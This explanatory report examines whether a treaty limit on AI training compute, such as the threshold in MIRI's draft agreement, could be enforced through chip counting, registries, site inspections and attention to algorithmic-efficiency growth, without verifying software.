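# Can a limit on superintelligence training be enforced without verifying software?

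## What a training threshold is and what must be checked

A training threshold is an agreed level, usually an amount of computing, above which training an artificial intelligence (AI) system is banned or requires permission. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed that states adopt one by treaty and keep it until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely. The states that signed would not trust each other, so each would want a way to check that the others were complying. They would have to check chips, buildings and power lines, which are big and expensive, as well as software, which one person can copy in minutes.

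Superintelligence usually means AI that far outdoes people at every kind of mental work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define it twice. Their paper contains a draft treaty with commentary, and it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants work towards superintelligence halted. In the introduction the word covers AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". In the treaty text it covers any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector can test for that, so the draft adds a presumption: anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation counts as trying to build superintelligence. In practice the numbers carry the ban. (The word has also become looser in public use. In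 September 2026 the US government renamed AI in general "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Treaty proposals keep the narrow sense.)

### From training to a number

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training adjusts these weights. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and a program adjusts the weights after each error. Post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks, often by rewarding good answers. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, and it does not change the weights.

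A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. FLOP and FLOP/s differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. The difference matters because a treaty limits total operations, while inspectors count chips, which are rated by speed.

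Scher and colleagues calculate how long 16 H100s, the Nvidia AI chips they use as a yardstick, would take to perform a given amount of computation. One H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. If each chip achieves half its 8-bit maximum, which the researchers call realistic but optimistic, all 16 together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, the chips reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

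*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes disagreement over whether a training threshold should cover only pretraining or also post-training and inference. The MIRI draft covers any process that optimises a model's weights and excludes methods, such as prompting, that do not change them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says, in a post explaining its threshold levels, that it would rather limit capabilities directly. But nobody knows a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Developers can estimate compute, the number of operations used in training, in advance. They can also forecast pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is a closely related measure. At a perplexity of 8, the model is on average as unsure of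 the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower values of both mean better predictions. Regularities called scaling laws let a developer predict from small experiments how far the loss will fall in a big run, so a treaty could in principle limit loss instead of compute. But loss means little until somebody ties it to real abilities, and scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and fixed data quality, both of which have changed. Compute is therefore a proxy, or what Scholefield and colleagues call an "initial filter" for models that deserve a closer look.

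### The levels in the MIRI draft

Article IV of the draft uses three levels. The table lists them alongside other proposals, existing laws and two models that the draft cites for comparison.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What happens at this level |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Threshold in a treaty proposal by Miotti and Wasil |
| 10²² | MIRI draft: anyone planning a larger run must report it and obtain approval |
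| 10²³ | MIRI draft: ban on larger post-training runs, aimed at models that predate the treaty |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft: ban on all larger training runs |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act: a model counts as posing "systemic risk"; also the threshold the group PauseAI proposes |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53: a model counts as a "frontier model" |

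The two laws set higher thresholds than nearly all the treaty proposals and require much less. In Europe, crossing the 10²⁵ threshold imposes duties on the developer but does not make the training illegal.

Under the draft, a state must report any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP beforehand and give the treaty's technical body access to all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must each approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model partway through and can order a pause. It can also license exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The draft therefore relies on inspectors reading the code for declared runs, which leaves undeclared runs as the hard case.

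Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, and they put the ban slightly below models that were near the state of the art that August. Those comparisons are more than a year old, and developers disclose so little that confident estimates exist for only some models. Frontier training compute has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI*. If that pace has held, the largest runs of December 2026 use about six times as much compute as those of August 2025, and the ban level is far below them. The Institute estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars, which a great many organisations could afford.

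That low price makes checking harder. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ on 1,000. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges this but gave it little weight. It set a low threshold because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs. Negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test-ban treaty made the opposite choice and left underground explosions legal because they were difficult to detect.

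By December 2026, calls for a limit had reached heads of government, but no state had accepted a binding level above which training must stop. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed legislation based on five principles, including outside testing and "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. However, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Nine governments and nine companies signed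 the Paris Call on 9 November. Its text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), refers to urgent progress on verification and commits developers to shutdown mechanisms, but contains no training threshold. The French group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. In the United States, legislation has largely stalled, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that this could change when Democrats take over Congress in January.

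### Finding out and stopping

Verifying a treaty means finding out what another party has done, while enforcing it means making a violation fail or leaving the violator worse off. Discussions of these treaties often conflate the two, but Scher and colleagues separate them. Their methods for detecting secret violations don't prevent open ones, for which they rely on export controls, sanctions and, in the extreme case, action to disrupt the offending project.

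If a state expels the inspectors and starts training on chips it has already declared, the others will know, but they may have little time to react. At the efficiency assumed above, 100,000 H100s pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁶ in about twelve days. Crossing the limit does not by itself produce superintelligence, and the draft sets the limit low partly to leave such a margin. It still acknowledges the concern that existing chips make this "breakout" time too short. If the parties scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's models, and it relies on good verification and political will to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

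A state that expects others to catch it early has less reason to break the limit, so verification directly helps enforcement. Hardware also links the two, because whoever controls the supply of chips can refuse to sell them to a violator, while nobody can withhold an idea that way.

### Three things that "software" can mean

"Software" can mean the workload running on known chips, the algorithms and know-how behind training, or the weights of a finished model. A treaty might manage without checking software in one of these senses and still fail because of software in another.

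The workload is the computation a set of chips is carrying out. Inspectors may know exactly where a data centre is and how many chips it holds without knowing whether those chips are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Working chips draw power and send data to one another in patterns that vary with the workload. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors that operators could fit to existing machines to report these patterns over time. These devices cannot show what is being computed, so an inspector has to infer it from the patterns. Because a threshold is a total, the inspector must also add up the computation in a run that may stop, restart and move between sites. Amodei's waiting period would raise a similar difficulty, since it restricts what a company uses a finished model for, and a model that is improving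 its successor runs on the same chips as one that is drafting emails.

Algorithms and know-how are the methods of training: the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the choice and preparation of data. They sit in files, in papers and in people's heads, and give off no heat that a verifier could detect. Trying out a new method takes some computing, but the MIRI draft lets anyone run experiments below 10²² FLOP without telling anybody. A verifier can therefore mostly look only at people. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work to be of some use. They also hope to find indirect evidence in declared training runs, where an unfamiliar technique would probably mean that somebody had been doing banned research.

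Training produces a file of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training leaves a large physical trace, but it is over by the time the file exists. A stored copy draws no power, and stealing one leaves the original in place. Only running the model creates a new trace, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did. The draft treats publicly released weights as impossible to recall. It allows for their continued use and restricts only large modifications, which is the purpose of the separate 10²³ limit. This approach works as long as the released models are not themselves dangerous. Once a model exists that can do catastrophic harm or automate AI research, a limit on training comes too late, and states would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures.

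Chips are much easier to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives four reasons: large collections of them can be detected, people can be denied access to them, their capacity can be measured, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. A chip also can't be copied the way software can, so when an inspector seals one, there is no duplicate in use elsewhere.

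Hardware checks can put an upper bound on computation without anyone seeing the code. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives the most operations they can have performed. This bound is informative for 16 H100s, which would need two years to reach the banned threshold. It is nearly useless for a data center with 100,000 of them, which could cross the threshold within hours, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were running. The bound also covers only the chips that have been found, so it depends on a reliable chip registry.

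Even a perfect count of operations would leave the algorithms out. Researchers express the combined effect as effective compute:

E = C × A

Here C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute yields relative to a base year. A is 1 in the base year. If better methods later raise it to 2, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the base year. The MIRI draft tries to hold down both C and A, by capping compute and restricting research, because E can still grow if a treaty limits only one of them.

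The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that its numbers are a bet on A. It is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP will not be enough to produce a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins, and that 10²² FLOP will not be enough with methods people discover illegally afterwards. One reader of its post thought 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough, which is about 27 hours on a single H100, and advised building a plan that never has to enforce a limit that low.

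## Counting and locating the chips

The lowest training threshold states can enforce depends first on how many chips they fail to count. A hidden cluster (a group of chips connected to work on one job) can run a forbidden workload without disguising it, because no inspector is there to see it. Verifiers therefore have to keep hidden clusters too small to matter, and they can calculate that size with simple arithmetic.

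### How small a hidden cluster must be

The most computation that a group of chips can put into a training run is

C = N × F × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, F is the speed of each in FLOP/s, u is utilisation (the share of that speed the chips reach in practice) and t is the running time in seconds. An H100-class chip with a speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40% utilisation does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 1,000 of them do 4 × 10¹⁷. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Sixteen chips would need about five years.

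Scher and colleagues give two years for 16 chips, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and a rate about two and a half times as fast. A careful verifier should plan for the faster rate, since a cheater will use it if the training method allows.

| H100-class chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (16-bit, 40%) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (8-bit, 50%) | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP (16-bit, 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | 495 years |
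| 100 | 9.5 months | 4 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | 29 days |

At the slower rate, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, which is 1,000 chips for a month or 80 chips for a year. So if inspectors usually take a year to find a hidden site, any site with more than about 80 chips will have finished the training run before they arrive. At the faster rate, the figure is about 32 chips. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times higher, inspectors could miss about 8,000 chips for a year at the slower rate before a run reached it.

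Eighty H100s fill ten ordinary servers. With cooling, they draw roughly 110 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars draw, and they cost about $2.5 million at 2025 prices.

This is why the MIRI draft bans anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. (An H100-equivalent is enough hardware of any kind to match one H100.) But the owner of a legal 16-chip cluster can still pass 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft requires approval, in one to three weeks without anyone knowing. Several owners could also pool their chips over the internet, if training works well enough over slow connections. Better algorithms also make every cluster in the table more dangerous each year.

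### From the factory to the rack

Verifiers could look for chips or for the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend doing both but relying mainly on the chips. They think a covert data centre may be difficult to detect, while advanced chips come from very few places.

The chips are made in factories run by TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States, SMIC in China and a few others. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a proposed US–China deal, says the two governments could easily control these factories by telling them to ship only to licensed customers and sending auditors to watch. Auditors can count the finished chips and compare them with the silicon going in. The comparison is imprecise, because some chips on every wafer are defective and a factory could report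 good ones as defective.

Efforts to count and locate chips are most likely to fail at China's own factories, even though their output is comparatively small. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that even if Huawei had made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, their combined computing power would be only about 5% of Nvidia's total. That is more reassuring to people worried about who is winning the AI race than to those enforcing a threshold, because losing track of one in 800 of those chips would leave 1,000 unmonitored. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

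After the factory, chips pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies, and some can go missing at each handover. A chain of custody records every handover, so it shows who last acknowledged having a chip. In November 2026 a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips turned up in Shanghai. Its maker, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How it reached China remains unconfirmed. Such a rack holds 72 chips. If each does the work of roughly two and a half H100s, the rack could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over five months.

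The best evidence on how much leaks out this way comes from American export controls, which have barred sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese buyers since 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI computing, adds up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations and reaches a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases account for almost 90% of that. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. Courts have yet to rule on most of these allegations.

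Most smuggling presumably goes undetected, so the researchers scaled the figure up. They assumed that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a middle guess of 25% based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Separately, they estimated the grey market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each handles. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

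A treaty might do better, because China's government would help police the chips. Selling them is currently legal inside China, which is why reporters can find the sellers and ask about their stock. A treaty that drove the trade underground would remove much of the evidence behind the estimate.

Small purchases are harder to spot than large ones. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, read Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. According to its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips in that time for about $1.7 million, and buyers often included such chips in large orders for many products. At that pace, the institutions would have 80 in about nine months. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a longer C4ADS study, traces another route through Southeast Asia.

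### A registry and declared sites

A registry lists every chip with its owner and location. Inspectors can visit a site and compare the chips in the racks with the list. Between visits, cameras can show whether anyone removes chips, or the chips can transmit their location.

The self-reporting works by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than one millisecond, the answer must come from less than 100 kilometres away. A cheater can't speed up the signal, and delaying it only makes the chip seem farther away. Scher and Thiergart note that the key is the weak point, because anyone who extracts it can answer for the chip from somewhere else.

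Nvidia plans to require location checks from cloud companies outside the US, though it has given no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to tell whether a chip was in Malaysia or Shanghai, but not to detect that somebody had moved a rack from a declared hall to an undeclared one across town.

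The harder problem is the chips already sold. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts sales from 2022 to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Little is publicly known about where they went. Epoch AI estimated that its list of chip clusters covered 10–20% of the world's total by computing power in early 2025, and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds so much variation in estimates of China's stock that it urges the US government to start monitoring cloud companies.

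Governments can count and locate chips better than the public can, because they can demand customer records from Nvidia and TSMC. Scher and colleagues would combine those records with compulsory reporting, intelligence work and inspections at short notice. They reject two less demanding options. Tracking only new chips would miss the existing stock, which could be used to train a dangerous model. Relying on owners to come forward would fail because the United States and China would each assume the other was holding chips back. Engineers also can't modify old chips remotely without the owner's cooperation, since the owner can decline the software update.

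Both the MIRI draft and Plan A then move the chips into declared sites that the other side may inspect. This makes enforcement much easier because, once the law bans large clusters everywhere else, inspectors who find 17 H100s outside the declared sites have found a violation, even if the chips were only running a weather model. A count at the declared sites can still miss that somebody has swapped working chips for broken ones, so inspectors would also have to test a sample.

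### Searching for undeclared sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding hidden sites as a separate goal from checking known ones. Its methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A run at the MIRI threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 1,000 chips for one month, so enforcing that threshold would require finding smaller projects than the methods were designed for.

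Satellites work best for finding large sites. Commercial satellites can resolve objects less than a metre across and identify cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can show the heat that chips give off. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that this detection could be evaded by building underground or pumping the heat into a lake or the sea. A cluster of 1,000 chips fits in a corner of a warehouse, so hiding it hardly requires such measures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents images as one independent check among several. Baker and colleagues class them as a supplement to stronger methods.

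Power use gives a rough measure of how much computing a site does, but even the US government lacks good figures for its own territory. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of data centres that draw a megawatt or more, to replace its estimates with figures for each facility. One megawatt runs about 700 H100s with their cooling, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about six weeks. The survey would miss many clusters that matter under the MIRI draft, even if every operator answered honestly. A dishonest operator could place the chips beside a power station or a factory, where another megawatt would be hard to notice. Wasil and colleagues accept that coarse readings may detect only large violations.

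Supplier records, customs data and bank transfers can reveal a site before it starts running. It is suspicious if a region imports far more chips than its declared data centres need. Shell companies can hide some of this evidence, and a state that makes its own chips or stockpiles old ones leaves no import record.

Data center construction also leaves written records. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes permit documents in which Chinese operators named the restricted chips they meant to install. They had little reason to hide this from their own authorities, but under a treaty they would have a reason to. Builders would therefore have to file their designs with inspectors, who would compare the finished building's power supply and cooling with the plans. Nuclear inspectors already do this at reactors and enrichment plants.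 The comparison catches a declared site that is growing larger than promised, but it misses a few racks in the back of an ordinary warehouse, because nobody files a design for them.

The remaining method is to rely on whistleblowers. Building a site takes electricians, buyers and engineers, and any of them might talk. Wasil and colleagues point to the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. In one 2016 case, three informants shared $83 million. Rewards on that scale would tempt someone at a project with hundreds of staff. But Baker and colleagues note that success depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and a site with ten servers needs only a handful. A state can also choose staff whose families live in the country and keep them away from foreigners. Whistleblowers are probably the best chance of finding a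 medium-sized site, but every method in this list is weak against the smallest ones.

### How many chips would escape

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, describes the US and China agreeing in 2029 to stop racing and hold off superintelligence until 2040. The group estimates with 80% confidence that under Plan A, the scenario's central proposal, China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power hidden. This assumes that the US carries out the plan competently and that China diverts chips competently, starting a year before the deal. The estimate counts only what China could take without leaving the US with unambiguous evidence.

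Astral Codex Ten reports the result as 1.5% of chips missed, close to the pessimistic end of the range. The post also applies this figure to China's own chips, a much smaller pool than the world's. Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's creators, says in the follow-up *Plan A* that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

A small percentage of the world's chips can still be many chips. In one branch of the scenario, about 500,000 H100-equivalents are hidden, out of about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. If they could all work together, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half and 10²⁶ FLOP in six days.

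This does not undermine Plan A, which aims to stop a secret project from overtaking everyone else. Plan A calculates that a project with so little of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to do that. The MIRI draft aims to keep everyone under a fixed limit, and exceeding that limit is no safer when the rest of the world has more chips.

With 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, a count that enforced a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by itself could miss no more than 80 of them, or one in 250,000, if it were to keep a hidden project below that level for a year. Nobody claims to be able to count that accurately. If the AI Futures Project's range applied to the same 20 million, between 20,000 and 280,000 would go uncounted, enough for 2.5 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Against a determined great power, then, counting alone could enforce only a threshold hundreds or thousands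 of times higher than the one in the draft.

That calculation is pessimistic in assuming that all the hidden chips could work on a single run for a year without anyone noticing. A real project would probably have to scatter them, and each extra site would increase the chance of discovery. Counting also works much better against companies, and against states with no chip factories or stockpile, since they would have to acquire their chips while both superpowers were watching.

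### Rented chips

A developer can train a model on rented chips, without owning or moving any. Epoch AI's smuggling figures, published in April 2026, leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice American export controls generally allowed at the time. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents are available to rent commercially, and treats that as the upper limit on what Chinese customers could be using.

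The US has since tightened its rules. From 19 November 2026, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Location checks can't enforce this, because the chips stay at their registered locations. Regulators need to know who the customers are, and customers can hide behind resellers or newly founded companies.

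Under a treaty, the host country would declare rented chips, so the count would include them, but the computation done on them would be hard to add up. A training threshold applies to a whole run, and a customer who rents from four providers under four names can keep the computation at each provider well below the threshold. The providers would have to pool their records, and even then they would know only how many chip-hours each customer had bought.

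Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, objects that American hardware is helping Chinese models to spread. A registry would not show this, because it records where a chip is and who owns it, not what the chip is computing. A declared site with 100,000 H100s, running for a year at 40% utilisation, could complete more than 1,200 training runs at the banned level without changing the chip count.

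## How better algorithms weaken a fixed compute limit

Effective compute is C × A, and counting chips can only ever limit C. Take the year the treaty is signed as the base year, so that A, algorithmic efficiency, starts at 1, and suppose that it grows by a factor g every year as researchers find better methods. A developer who trains right up to a fixed cap C then gets, after t years, effective compute of

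E(t) = C × gᵗ

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three a year, a figure cited in Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). At that rate, training is 3³ = 27 times as efficient after three years. A run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then comply with the treaty but reach a capability that required 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at signing. To hold capability where it was, the parties would have to divide the cap by 27, to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

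If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year (g = 10), they will be 1,000 times more efficient after three years. A training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would then produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP at signing. To hold capability constant, the limit would have to fall to 10²² FLOP after two years, which is the MIRI draft's current threshold for reporting runs, and to 10²¹ FLOP after three.

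Hidden chips gain value at the same rate. Three years after signing, at g = 3, three H100s running for a year are worth as much as the 80 that a verifier could afford to miss at the start, and at g = 10 a single chip does the same work in a month. (So few chips may lack the memory to train a large model, so this is only a rough guide.)

### How fast efficiency is growing

The factor of three is an average over past years, and newer estimates fall on both sides of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the different combinations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains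 multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

That is slower than three times a year, but 10¹⁹ FLOP is a hundred-thousandth of the draft's ban level, and companies do not publish their best methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of efficiency gains of ten times a year inside AI companies. Rumours are weak evidence, but the companies are the ones who know how fast their methods are improving.

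Two pieces of evidence from inside companies came out in November 2026, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed both. One is from OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* while arguing that developers should use loss as a shared safety measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the figures for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen material from OpenAI's codebase, and fits a line with one bend. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

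This does not mean that g rose sevenfold, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and the published curve doesn't separate that effect from better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the bend has a mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem it applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that any other explanation has to be more convincing.

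The flat part of the curve fits that account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite coming almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training. A sevenfold increase from a very low rate is less alarming than it sounds. The measurement is also in doubt, because the test set is small and OpenAI changed its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into pieces for the model) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, possibly without correcting for the change. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

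Even gw's explanation poses a problem for a treaty. If two years of research can accumulate and then take effect within months, efficiency will not grow along the smooth curve gᵗ, and a cap that looked safe at one annual review could be far too high by the next.

The other evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and reviewing internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. On that index, the pace of improvement was 1.9 times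 the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

A doubled pace doesn't determine g either, because faster growth in compute could also explain it. Frontier training compute has been growing about fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute has been growing about twelvefold. If the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its pace would take growth of 12² = 144-fold a year. That could mean efficiency is now growing 36-fold a year while compute still grows fourfold, or compute is growing 48-fold while efficiency still grows threefold. Neither extreme is likely, but finding the actual split would require knowing how much compute Anthropic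 used and what its researchers think the gains came from.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reports two restrictions. METR could not assess how much computing Anthropic devotes to making models more capable rather than safer, and it could not publish Anthropic's own estimate of how much progress came from fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be valuable to a government considering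 a compute cap, because a shortage of computing for experiments is an obvious possible bottleneck.

One critic thinks the doubling may have little to do with AI speeding up research. After METR's report appeared, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread running since 2024, that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast that year, when the company introduced reasoning models. These learn through large amounts of post-training to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024 but showed a similar speedup in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, as one would expect if Anthropic had simply adopted the same technique later. If so, the faster pace is still real, but there is less reason to expect another doubling.

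All this leaves g very uncertain. Three a year is a reasonable starting point for the period before 2026, but negotiators would be unwise to rule out ten now.

### Whether a cap slows research as well

Researchers test ideas by training models with them, so a limit on compute might slow the growth of A as well as holding down C. If A's growth slowed enough, erosion of the limit would be less of a problem.

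Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this against the historical record by cataloguing 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they were built on. For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total FLOP of all the experiments, including side experiments that test one component at a time, and the combined speed of the hardware. Barnett then counted how many of the 36 would have fitted under a given cap.

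About half of the 36 algorithmic improvements could have been developed under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that took between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, and nobody has to train a whole model to check that the answer is unchanged. But some of these nine need a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model over many chips, took a negligible number of operations but required hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

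Both caps are stricter than what the MIRI draft allows without supervision. The draft permits 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and its reporting level of 10²² FLOP applies to each run, whereas Barnett's caps cover all the experiments behind an innovation. More than half of the catalogue could presumably have come from research that the draft would allow without supervision. The draft also restricts research directly, and Barnett likewise concludes that caps need to be combined with other measures, such as legal ones.

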